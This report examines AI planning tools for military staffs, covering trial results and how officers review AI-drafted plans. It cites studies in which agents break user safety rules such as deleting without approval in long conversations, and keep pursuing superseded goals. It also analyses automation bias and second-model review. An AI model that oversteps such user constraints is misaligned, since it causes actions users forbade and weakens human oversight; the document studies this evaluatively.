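Planning usually takes several requests. A staff might ask a tool to analyse the order, draft three options, revise one, write the annexes and then update the timetable. If someone mentioned the hospital only in the first request, the tool may no longer take it into account by the last.

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 103 tasks involving email, files, finance and similar office work. For example, a user might ask an agent to clean up an inbox but get approval before deleting anything, and then, after many harmless exchanges, ask it to resume the job. In some runs the user repeated the safety rule at that point, and in others the rule appeared only earlier in the conversation.

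In long conversations, GPT-5.5 finished the task but broke the rule in 12.4 percent of runs when the user did not repeat the rule, and in 1.0 percent when the user did. The rate was also 1.0 percent in short conversations where the user did not repeat it, so the problem came from combining a long conversation with an old instruction. The other six models also broke the rule more often in long conversations when the user didn't repeat it.

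The long conversations contained only about 6,000 tokens, or roughly 4,500 words. A large operation order with its annexes can be much longer. The rule was still in the conversation, but the models failed to apply it.

Even a small risk adds up over many decisions. Shen and colleagues show that if the chance of breaking a rule at each opportunity never falls below ε, the chance of at least one breach in n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. If a tool makes 14 decisions that could affect the hospital, each with a risk of at least 5 percent (an invented figure), the chance of at least one breach is at least 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51 percent. A staff that repeats the rule before each decision may keep the risk much lower.

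Language models may stop following prohibitions sooner than requirements, which would make anti-goals less reliable. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested 12 models in a scripted software-debugging session with three formatting requirements and five prohibitions. At the fifth turn, Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73 percent of the time. By the sixteenth turn, that fell to 33 percent, but the model still included a required incident number every time. Of the four models with detailed results, three showed this pattern and one, Gemma 4 31B, was almost unaffected.

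A planning tool with the same weakness could put "bridge by 06:00" at the top of every draft and still stop accounting for the hospital. An officer who saw the deadline there might assume the tool was following the rest of the intent. But a ban on bullet points is trivial, and models may follow a rule protecting a hospital more reliably because their training also discourages harm to civilians. Gamage acknowledges that rules with real consequences still need testing.

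Software can also delete an instruction outright. When a conversation grows too long, many agents replace its older parts with a summary. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) warns that this can silently erase constraints. If the summary includes the bridge and the deadline but leaves out the hospital, the tool cannot apply that part of the intent.

One remedy is to store the constraint outside the conversation. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes a robot arm that has to avoid an obstacle. By the time the arm gets close, tens of thousands of tokens may separate the model from the original warning, so the system stores the obstacle's position separately and checks every route against it before the arm moves. A planning tool could store the zone around the hospital in the same way.

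Long runs don't always make a model lose its main goal. In the simulated fund, every newer model that Menon and colleagues tested kept to its assigned goal almost perfectly for 30 steps, despite the pressure to change it. Together with the results on safety rules, this suggests that a planning tool is more likely to keep following its main goal (the bridge) than a safety rule (the hospital), though the experiments differ too much to prove it.

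The newer models did worse when they took over from a weaker one. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini run the fund until it had drifted from its goal, then gave the full record to another model. Qwen3-235B and Gemini-2.5-Flash kept drifting, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the assigned goal. In a second simulation, of a hospital emergency room, most models recovered. This matters to headquarters such as Indo-Pacific Command, which had to prepare to replace its models at short notice, because a new model that takes over a half-finished plan may repeat the old model's misreading of the intent.

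### Old intent after new events

When commanders revise their intent, a tool may keep planning for the old one, sometimes because the change never reached it. For example, if the brigade commander announces over the radio that the tanks will use the ford instead of the bridge, a tool that receives only written orders will keep planning for the bridge.

A tool may keep pursuing its old goal after its instructions are updated. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in the original prompt to minimising emissions without sending a separate message to announce the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. A version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasoned at greater length before acting usually switched. A staff that edits the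 intent paragraph in a long planning file should therefore also tell the tool that the intent has changed.

Some models only partly adopted a new goal. In a further experiment, models had instructions to reduce emissions first and switch to profit after passing a set threshold. Most of the newer models recognised when to switch. But when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after a long first phase, many invested new money for profit without selling the low-emission stocks they already held.

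A planning tool could make a similar mistake after the enemy blows up the bridge. It might send the tanks to the ford but leave the engineers, fuel trucks and traffic police on their way to the old crossing. The new route would look right on the map, but the tasks that the tool had not changed would be wrong.

COA-GPT couldn't make such changes by itself. Each unit followed its first command until the battle ended or someone issued a new plan. Tambwekar and colleagues also left mid-game revisions of a player's strategy to future research. With tools like these, the staff has to notice that the intent has changed, enter the new version and check every task that depended on the old one.

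## What have trials of AI planning tools found?

In public trials, AI planning tools have produced options far faster than human staffs. In one trial, the best tool's options were workable about twice as often as its human competitors' options. But none of the published results show how often the options matched the commander's intent, and most of the numbers come from the organisations that ran the trials or sold the tools.

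### DASH-2: ten options in eight seconds

The US Air Force has run the longest series of trials, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each two-week sprint in Las Vegas, software teams build tools for battle management, the job of directing aircraft and weapons during a fight. Military battle managers then use the tools in simulations.

DASH-2, held in July 2025, covered "match effectors", the task of choosing the best available weapon system to destroy a given target. Six companies and one Air Force team took part. According to the official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, developers first watched crews work without software and then built tools to help them. The final demonstrations compared crews with and without the tools.

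Major General Robert Claude told reporters that human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) notes that this made the software 400 times faster per option. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiments, gave a much lower figure in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, saying the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. The two men may have timed different things, since software can produce options in seconds but a person still has to read them and choose.

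Claude and Henley also described the quality of the options differently. Claude said the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* adds that some options used infrared-guided weapons when it was cloudy. Henley described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance".

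Both descriptions can be true, because human crews make mistakes too. But neither man gave the crews' error rate. The official account reports that about 70 percent of one tool's recommendations were valid, and estimates that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent.

Software that produces more options than a human crew also produces more bad ones, even at the same error rate. Two companies' tools each generated over 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 30 percent of those were invalid, an officer would face 90 bad options per problem, compared with about one among three options from a human crew. With three minutes per problem, the officer would have 0.6 seconds to check each option. In practice, officers would look only at the top few, so the error rate among the highest-ranked options matters most, but the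 Air Force hasn't published that rate.

Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the tools could rank their recommendations by "the commander's intent and the evolving situation". He didn't say whether a commander had agreed with the rankings. The Air Force could have checked by asking a commander to rank ten of the options and correlating that ranking with the tools' ranking, as Winner and colleagues did with human subordinates.

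### DASH-3: 97 percent against 48

In the DASH-3 trial in September 2025, tools from six companies and an Air Force team had a larger task, which was to generate sequences of actions with supporting aircraft, refuelling and timing. Personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on the same kinds of problem, which included planning an air strike, moving aircraft from a damaged base, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled Navy ship.

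Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the tools took less than a minute and that 97 percent of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options met that standard. According to *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026), "viable" essentially meant that a plan could work given constraints such as fuel and the mix of forces.

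The human planners were at a disadvantage that those numbers don't reflect. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund explained that the organisers deliberately took them outside their normal training. Most had experience of air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. The participants also had to use unclassified imitations of their usual networks and data, under time pressure that the organisers designed to cause stress.

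Before the trial, the people and the software received the same briefing material, about 20 pages long. It included the commander's intent and spreadsheets of weapons data, such as each missile's chance of defeating a given target. Under pressure, people often forgot or misremembered what they had read, while the best software retained all of it.

The company behind the 97 percent score had also prepared the material by putting all the data into a consistent form, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written passages for the software. The one-minute planning time doesn't include this work, which somebody in a real headquarters would have to repeat whenever the data changed.

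The published figures also compare the best of seven tools, at 97 percent, with a typical human result of 48 percent. The Air Force hasn't published scores for the best human team, which may have done much better than that, or for the worst tool, which may have done much worse than the best one.

The result also doesn't show that the tools had overcome the weather errors of DASH-2. The simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so the organisers added events such as airfield closures by hand. A tool that still recommended infrared weapons on cloudy days might not have scored any lower.

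Despite these problems, 97 percent is an impressive score on a task with so many constraints. It is good evidence that software can check fuel, timing and weapons better than a tired crew in an unfamiliar situation, but weaker evidence that it can produce finished plans. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that people could build on. Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

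Henley's article describes the task as finding actions that "align with the commander's intent", but the published score covers only viability and tactical validity. The evaluators may have considered intent when they judged validity, but if so, the Air Force hasn't explained how.

### The Air Force trials of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool in an experiment called MASH. The first recommended what to do about a target, the second matched weapons or other capabilities to that action, and the third built a course of action around the match. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier. With the tools, the team could finish five or six in the same time.

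Some of that improvement may have come from a week's practice. The airmen and Space Force members who used the tools also evaluated them, while the developers sat behind them and changed the software in response to their comments. This is a good way to improve a tool quickly, but it is not an independent test. In *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way, and he described only early trends in speed and in the number of viable options.

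Linking tools also gives errors more chances to spread. Suppose each of the three tools is right 90 percent of the time, their errors are independent, and none corrects another's mistakes. All three will be right only 0.9³, or about 73 percent, of the time. If the first tool recommends destroying a bridge that the commander wants to use, the other two could work correctly and still produce a plan to destroy it.

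Another DASH took place in July 2026. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures for speed or viability. The scenarios included mid-simulation changes to the rules of engagement, which govern when and how forces may use weapons. Such changes would be useful for testing whether a tool stops recommending actions that the commander has just prohibited. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such a problem may have several viable options, and choosing between them depends on what the commander values.

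The Army tried a newer version of COA-GPT at Fort Irwin in California the same month. Its program manager said that clearly communicating intent to machines across a team of soldiers and systems is a major scientific hurdle, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). The new version lets leaders at several levels direct the AI by drawing on a shared map, which may convey a route or a boundary better than a written paragraph does. The Army published the announcement during the exercise, and it contains no results.

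### Three brigade orders at Fort Polk

A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI throughout its planning at Fort Polk, an Army training centre in Louisiana, but its officers made the tactical decisions themselves. Three of the brigade's captains, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, described the exercise for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. The staff produced three complete brigade orders, each in roughly 23 hours, and left two thirds of the available time to subordinate units.

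When the division's order arrived, the staff used a tool to extract tasks, constraints and deadlines, and sent the battalions a warning order within an hour. For one defensive operation, the lead planner put on a headset and talked through the plan in front of a map for 20 minutes, while the intelligence and artillery officers added details. Thirty minutes later, a second tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade order.

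The brigade's executive officer also used a tool to generate difficult questions about the plan, such as what would happen to the artillery schedule if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early. The staff then discussed the questions in a meeting.

The section chiefs caught several kinds of error in the tools' output:

- wrong unit designations
- inverted phase lines, the lines on a map that units use to coordinate their movement
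- invented names for control measures, such as boundaries or checkpoints, that didn't exist in the original order
- time and distance calculations that were off by 30 to 60 minutes.

The captains warn that any of these could have led to soldiers firing on their own side or missing a linkup. In the bridge example, tanks that take the ford reach the garrison at 17:30, so a 30-minute error would use up all their spare time and a 60-minute error would make them late.

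All four are errors of fact, which a careful officer can find with the division's order, a map and a calculator. The captains don't report any test of whether the drafts served the commander's purpose. They also don't say how many errors of each kind they found, and they couldn't list any that everyone missed.

The captains did not ask AI to generate courses of action or determine the commander's intent. They argue that developing a course of action takes tactical imagination, a feel for the ground and the enemy, and a sense of how much risk the commander will accept. At this stage, a headquarters also decides which part of the operation will be decisive. The captains believed an officer can't hand intent, risk or the authority to fire to a machine because these are part of command responsibility, not because a regulation prohibited it.

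This was a cautious choice, but it means the exercise can't show whether a tool's own courses of action would have fitted the intent. It does suggest that people could also protect intent by explaining the plan aloud and having software put it into the Army's format. The captains say that intent often gets lost when staffs turn speech into a written order. A transcript should help, though it contains only what people said.

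The captains believe their brigade planned faster than most, but no other brigade planned the same operations without AI for comparison. Their tools also had a reliable connection and used unclassified data, and a brigade can't count on either in war.

### Did AI make mission analysis better or just faster?

At the Army's Command and General Staff College, 14 students did mission analysis in the usual way while two others used AI agents. According to Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026), the larger team took about five hours, or roughly 70 person-hours. The pair took two hours, or four person-hours, including an hour to set up the agents.

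The experimenters scored the AI team's briefing by its "equivalence" to the human team's, with 100 percent meaning an exact match. The briefing scored 60 percent overall and 90 percent without the slides that relied heavily on maps and diagrams, which the agents couldn't draw. It also lacked some risk assessments because of gaps in the agents' instructions.

Equivalence to the students' work is a poor measure of whether a plan fits the commander's intent. If the 14 students had misread the commander, an AI team would have scored higher by making the same mistake than by reading the intent correctly. The article describes the AI team's mission statements as clearer and more concise than the students', an improvement that would lower a strict equivalence score. It doesn't report whether the scorers knew which team had produced each briefing.

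Thunderforge's results are harder to assess. Scale AI, the main contractor, sponsored an advertisement for an eBook, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, which offers to "compress strategic and operational planning time by 36%". *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary, reports a narrower result from independent testing by "a leading defense research organization", in which planning teams completed mission analysis 36 percent faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups. Neither text names the organisation, and its report does not appear to be public.

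Mission analysis is one of the seven planning steps. If it took a third of the total planning time, cutting it by 36 percent would shorten the whole process by 12 percent. It is also unclear whether the teams took 36 percent less time or worked at a 36 percent higher rate. Ten hours of work would fall to 6.4 hours in the first case and to about 7.4 in the second.

Control groups would make this trial better designed than most of the others. But the 36 percent is so far only the vendor's claim, and without the evaluator's report, outsiders can't tell how many teams took part, how experienced they were, who judged the quality, or whether the judges considered intent.

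Scale AI has also published its own test, *MA-Bench*, with results less favorable to AI. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and a total of 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for a good mission analysis. Twenty language models wrote analyses of up to 3,000 words, and another model marked them. The best model met 62 percent of the requirements.

On average, the main group of 16 models met 58 percent of the requirements when a single document contained the answer, but only 33 percent when they had to infer a judgement that no document stated. They met 66 percent of the requirements on the higher headquarters' mission and intent, one of their better results. This figure is probably the closest thing to a published score for how well current models read intent from an order, although the models did best where the documents stated the answer.

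In one crisis scenario, the United States declares a no-fly zone to protect Cuban civilians. The commander must also prepare plans for regime change, which need separate approval. A good analysis has to keep the two apart, because mixing them would help rivals portray the protection of civilians as a pretext for invasion, which is effectively an anti-goal. Claude Opus 5 failed a related requirement in one of its analyses because it didn't explain how protecting civilians would weaken the regime, although it listed the regime's weaknesses and recommended releasing evidence of the killings.

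About six in ten failures were omissions, which are easy to miss in a well-written document. Every analysis also contained three to five of the specific mistakes on the experts' list. Each mistake of the most serious kind deducts nine points, as many as an analysis gains for meeting one of the most important requirements, but it doesn't disqualify the analysis.

Nobody knows how a human staff would score, because the experts wrote no analyses of their own. Each analysis would have taken a planning team a week or more. Experts also disagree about marking. Four planners marked the same 190 items and split evenly on 26 of them.

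### Viability is not agreement with intent

The trials measured quite different things, and only *MA-Bench* published a score that deals with intent directly:

| Trial | Published results | Measure of agreement with intent |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-2 | Speed, number of options, validity | None |
| DASH-3 | Speed, viability and tactical validity | None |
| MASH, May 2026 | Tasks completed, early trends | None |
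| DASH, July 2026 | No figures | None |
| Fort Polk | Hours per order, kinds of error | None |
| Staff college | Hours, likeness to the students' briefing | None |
| Thunderforge | Speed and quality of mission analysis | Unknown |
| *MA-Bench* | Share of experts' requirements met | Partial, for mission analysis only |

A high viability score puts a limit on how many options can be useful, but doesn't show how many are. Suppose a tool and a human staff each produce 100 options, with the same viability as in DASH-3. The other numbers are invented:

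| | Viable | Viable and within intent |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 97 | 40 |
| Human staff | 48 | 45 |

In this example, the tool does twice as well on viability, but the staff gives the commander more usable options. The real numbers could equally favour the tool, because the software in DASH-3 retained the whole briefing, including the commander's intent, when people forgot parts of it.

### A test that would measure intent

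The Air Force could turn DASH-3 into a test of intent fairly cheaply, because its participants already received the commander's intent with their briefing. The test could extend Shattuck's method:

1. The commander writes the intent, then a sealed list of outcomes that would make a plan unacceptable. Some of these should not appear in the briefing but should follow from the purpose. The commander also writes down how to trade time against casualties and other costs.
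2. People working alone, people with a tool and the tool by itself all receive the same material. The organisers record the time anyone spends preparing data.
3. Partway through, the organisers announce a surprise like Shattuck's first one, which rules out the assigned task but not the purpose.
4. Each group submits a first choice and two alternatives. An editor puts them all into the same format so that the style doesn't reveal who wrote them.
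5. Experienced planners judge whether each option is viable. Separately, the commander judges whether it would achieve the purpose within the limits on the sealed list. Neither knows the source.
6. The organisers publish how many options were viable and within the intent, how many were only one of these, and how many were neither.

At the bridge, the heavy artillery barrage would probably pass the planners' check but fail the commander's. A plan to send two companies across with only enough boats for one might pass the commander's check but fail the planners'.

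The organisers could also check whether each group listed the limits before planning. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of nine language models in 136 military scenarios, gives separate scores for identifying constraints and for violating them. This is useful because a tool can list the hospital as a constraint and still fire missiles past it.

The test would have to be larger than most of the trials so far. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 50 and 70 percent agreement, the organisers would need about 93 independent options from each group. They would actually need more, because options from the same team or for the same commander wouldn't be independent, as in Shattuck's experiment. Several commanders should take part, and each should see a few options twice to show how consistent their judgements are.

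Some researchers doubt that accuracy is a sensible standard for military planning. In *A challenging case for Artificial Intelligence*, a British paper from 2024, Turner, Leggatt and colleagues argue that large operations have no correct plan, only better and worse ones, and that AI should be judged by how useful it is to planners. In their evaluation, two former planners on the research team used prototype tools to work through the 1943 invasion of Sicily. The proposed test allows for the lack of a correct plan, since the commander can accept any option within the limits.

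A good result would also hold only for a limited time. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 testing practices and concluded that results for AI agents may not carry over to the field. An agent that stores memories can change from week to week without anyone updating it, and it may choose sources or tools that the testers never saw. The paper recommends making narrower claims about what a system can do and setting conditions for when the evidence expires. For a planning tool, the claim might cover one version of the software planning river crossings for a brigade. If the headquarters replaced the underlying model, it would need to repeat the test.

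## Can staff officers notice when a plausible plan is wrong?

Staff officers can notice when a plausible plan is wrong, but nobody knows how often they do. Researchers have tested soldiers and cadets on approving air strikes and identifying aircraft, and civilians on reviewing AI-written plans for office work. No published experiment seems to have given staff officers AI-written military plans with known errors and counted how many they found.

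### How a bad plan gets through

Suppose a planning tool drafts an attack on a bridge in which two companies cross the river by boat at the same time, although the battalion has boats for only one. An officer has ten minutes to read the draft, which is neat, uses the right vocabulary and has the battalion taking the bridge by 06:00.

The officer may remember that the battalion is short of boats but assume that the software has newer figures. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. It can lead to commission errors, in which someone acts on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which someone fails to act because the system gave no warning. For example, if the tool hasn't flagged a problem, the officer might not check whether missiles will pass the hospital. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders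 Know?* describes "accept-and-forget" thinking, in which leaders assume that the machine has already checked the answer.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. An officer who notices the boat shortage may try to fix the draft by having the boats make two trips, without asking whether the second company should cross at all. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on oversight and reports that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own. The brigade at Fort Polk avoided some of this by talking its plan through before the software drafted the order.

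Officers who rely on planning software can also lose the skill to spot its errors, though this takes longer to do harm. An officer whose software has estimated the time for every river crossing for two years may no longer sense that 20 minutes is too short. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Planning tools are probably too new for anyone to have measured this effect in staff officers.

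Time pressure makes all of these problems worse. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one request after another stop paying attention. They also cite research on experienced programmers who assumed code was correct because it had passed its tests. A staff officer could likewise assume that a plan serves the commander's purpose because it has passed the checks on fuel and timing.

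### The Army War College wargame

The best-known military example comes from a wargame at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe in *AI Command and Staff* a team on a course for theatre army staffs that had access to Donovan, a Scale AI product running GPT-4o. The organisers discouraged the team from using it at the start because of what they had seen in earlier experiments. The players asked it for a solution as soon as the rules allowed.

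The tool's first plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources. The team built on it and did not realise it was flawed until thirty minutes into the game. Even then, one member deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf believe the delay nearly made the team lose the game.

The team did find the error, so this also shows that people can notice when a plausible plan is wrong. But the player's remark is a clear case of automation bias, because the contrary evidence was already available. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". They describe one team in one game, without a comparison team that started from a flawed human plan. That comparison matters because officers can also cling to a bad plan when a colonel wrote it.

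GPT-4o's technical limits are now outdated. In early 2026, panels at the US Army War College gave the college's oral examination to four newer commercial systems, and all four passed. The players' behaviour is still relevant, because a better model doesn't make people less inclined to defer to it, and they may defer more because its mistakes are rarer.

Wilcox and Metcalf also argue that generative AI can't reason about situations without precedent, because it depends on patterns in its training data. Their example is an exercise on 1 July 2025 in which student Army strategists wrote a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Donovan never mentioned Taiwan, but neither did the students, and Taiwan's importance in a crisis between the United States and China is hardly unprecedented.

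The general claim that a model trained on existing work can't produce something new has also proved wrong. Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026, solving a problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. This doesn't show that models handle surprises well in war, because a computer can check a proof, while a commander may never learn whether a different plan would have worked better.

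The Taiwan exercise is better evidence of a different problem, because the people and the software missed the same thing and neither corrected the other. The lead facilitator, who was not writing a proposal, noticed what they had missed.

### Experiments with aircraft and air strikes

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had about 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and randomly varied whether the advice was right.

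People with the least AI background changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Participants who had got every practice round right changed their answers 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who had got none right. Some of these changes were corrections, so the figures measure how much people relied on the advice rather than how often it misled them. Still, they suggest that an officer who has lost the skill of planning will rely more on the tool.

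In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the experiment with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice 3.9 percent of the time and the civilians 9.0 percent.

Those percentages make both groups look more reliable than they were, because they include rounds in which the advice was right. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice, their statistical model estimated rates of 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the civilians. The cadets still did better, perhaps because of their training, but the experiment can't show the cause.

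Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time, which they interpret as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgment. The true figure is probably lower, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start, and had no reason to switch, would have counted as rejecting the advice. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, about 524 rounds should have included AI advice, and the analysis covers 516.

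The cadets switched almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent against 4.6 percent). This is sensible if the description is accurate, but a vendor's unverified marketing claims could have the same effect.

Reviewing a plan differs from this task in important ways. The cadets committed to an answer before they saw the advice, so the experiment couldn't measure anchoring. The War College team saw the software's answer first, as a staff officer reviewing an AI-written draft would. The cadet experiment also couldn't measure omission errors. And the cadets only had to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, while a staff officer may have to find one wrong assumption among a hundred correct ones.

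A larger study of serving personnel found the opposite of automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from software than when it came from intelligence officers, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information eliminated the gap.

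People may behave differently in an experiment than in a long war. A reader commenting on *AI for Military Support* (Schneier on Security, 2026) contrasts the result with reports that Israeli operators approved AI-selected targets in Gaza in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions made in seconds are probably wrong, so the contrast may be smaller than it seems.

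Distrust also doesn't make someone good at finding errors. Suppose a tool produces 100 plans, 20 of them bad, and a suspicious officer rejects 50 of the 100 at random. On average, the officer will reject 10 bad plans and 40 good ones, and let the other 10 bad plans through. To measure whether officers notice bad plans, researchers need to compare how often officers reject bad plans with how often they reject good ones.

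Surveys give even less direct evidence on that question. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 what would make them trust AI in strategic decisions. They trusted it more for non-lethal purposes, with some human control and with international oversight. This suggests that senior officers don't trust AI blindly, but their survey answers may not predict what they do when they are tired. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices* used realistic simulations instead, and suggests that people sometimes give no weight to an AI tool's data.

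### Experiments with written plans

The closest experiment to a staff officer's task involved civilians. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and a draft based on it. The researchers planted a plausible error in three of the plans. One had a wrong step, one included irrelevant steps, and one lacked an essential step, as a plan for the bridge would if it left out the engineers' inspection. Participants gave less accurate feedback on the flawed plans than on the sound ones.

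Before giving feedback, some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Others had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group did neither. The assumption group accepted the fewest flawed plans and the what-if group accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. Participants considered the what-if question more helpful than identifying assumptions, so staff officers may not be good judges of which checks work.

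The adjusted results contradict the unadjusted ones. After the researchers controlled for differences between people and tasks, the group that identified assumptions had the lowest accuracy instead of the highest, and its odds of giving accurate feedback were 55 percent lower than the control group's. The order of all four groups is exactly reversed, possibly because of a coding mistake. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the study is weak evidence for either question.

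Other research suggests that readers look for the wrong signs of quality. In a trivia competition described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), coherent reasoning predicted that an AI answer was correct, but people relied on features such as quotations. Staff officers might similarly trust a military plan because it is full of correct unit names and doctrinal terms.

Adding a human reviewer can make the result worse. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which people answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Help from a language model improved their accuracy by 10 percent. But when the researchers made the model's answers equally likely to be right or wrong, people using the model were 4 percent less accurate than the model alone.

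### The arithmetic of review

In the Air Force's DASH-2 trial, two companies' tools each produced about 300 options per problem. If an officer needs two minutes to review each option, checking one tool's options for one problem would take about ten hours. Eight officers could share the work and finish in about 75 minutes, but none of them would see every option. Breaking Defense calculated that the software in that trial produced 1.25 options a second. At two minutes per review, it would take 150 officers to keep up.

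Experts from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, told Breaking Defense (2023) that people can check a draft much faster than they can write one. This is reasonable for a single draft. In DASH-3, people took about 19 minutes to plan. If each check took two minutes, an officer could review nine options in that time. Reviewing 300 would take ten hours, which makes it a poor method when the staff needs only one good option.

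Two minutes per option is also optimistic. It may be enough to compare an arrival time with a deadline, but an officer needs longer to work out whether a plan would leave the tanks on the wrong side of the river. Checking 300 options at 15 minutes each would take 75 hours.

DefenseScoop reporter Lawrence quotes an official named Creed promising that "humans will review every line of what an LLM produces". Creed was discussing writers who use language models, and the promise is realistic for a single document. A staff that reviewed every planning option this closely would lose the time the software had saved.

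A more accurate tool makes fewer errors, but it can also make reviewers less likely to catch the ones that remain. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate tools than with tools whose accuracy varied. Suppose one tool makes 30 bad plans in 100 and officers catch 80 percent of them, so six get through. A better tool makes only three bad plans in 100, but officers have stopped expecting errors and catch just one. Two bad plans get through, which is an improvement, but the officers' detection rate has fallen from 80 to 33 percent. If conditions change and the tool starts making 30 bad plans in 100, 20 could get through before the officers adjust.

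### Filters, samples and a second model

Filtering is the obvious way to reduce 300 options to a number people can read. Software can discard every option that needs too many boats or leaves a span too weak for tanks, but it can't apply a limit that nobody has entered, such as a ban on firing missiles past the hospital.

A filter can also discard good plans. If it requires every option to use the road bridge, nobody will see the one that uses the unguarded railway bridge. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this problem from automation bias, in which the commander sees the alternatives but gives them too little weight. The staff could guard against it by reading ten randomly chosen discarded options, which would take 20 minutes. They should also check that the top five options aren't all the same boat crossing with different start times.

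Sampling usually catches common errors but often misses rare ones. Suppose the staff reviews 30 of the 300 options, picked at random. If 30 of the 300 share a fault, the sample has about a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only three have the fault, the chance falls to about 27 percent. Even when the sample includes a faulty plan, the officer still has to recognise the fault. Finding no faults in the sample is also weak evidence that the plan the commander chooses is sound, so that plan needs its own full review.

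A second model could review all 300 options within minutes. Suppose it misses 20 percent of the bad plans and an officer misses half. If their mistakes are independent, only 10 percent of the bad plans get past both. If the officer misses everything that the model misses, 20 percent do. Knowing that a model has already checked the plans could also make the officer less careful. If the officer then missed 80 percent of the bad plans that the model let through, 16 percent would get past both. An officer working alone would miss 50 percent, so a second model is worth having, but it may help less than the staff expects.

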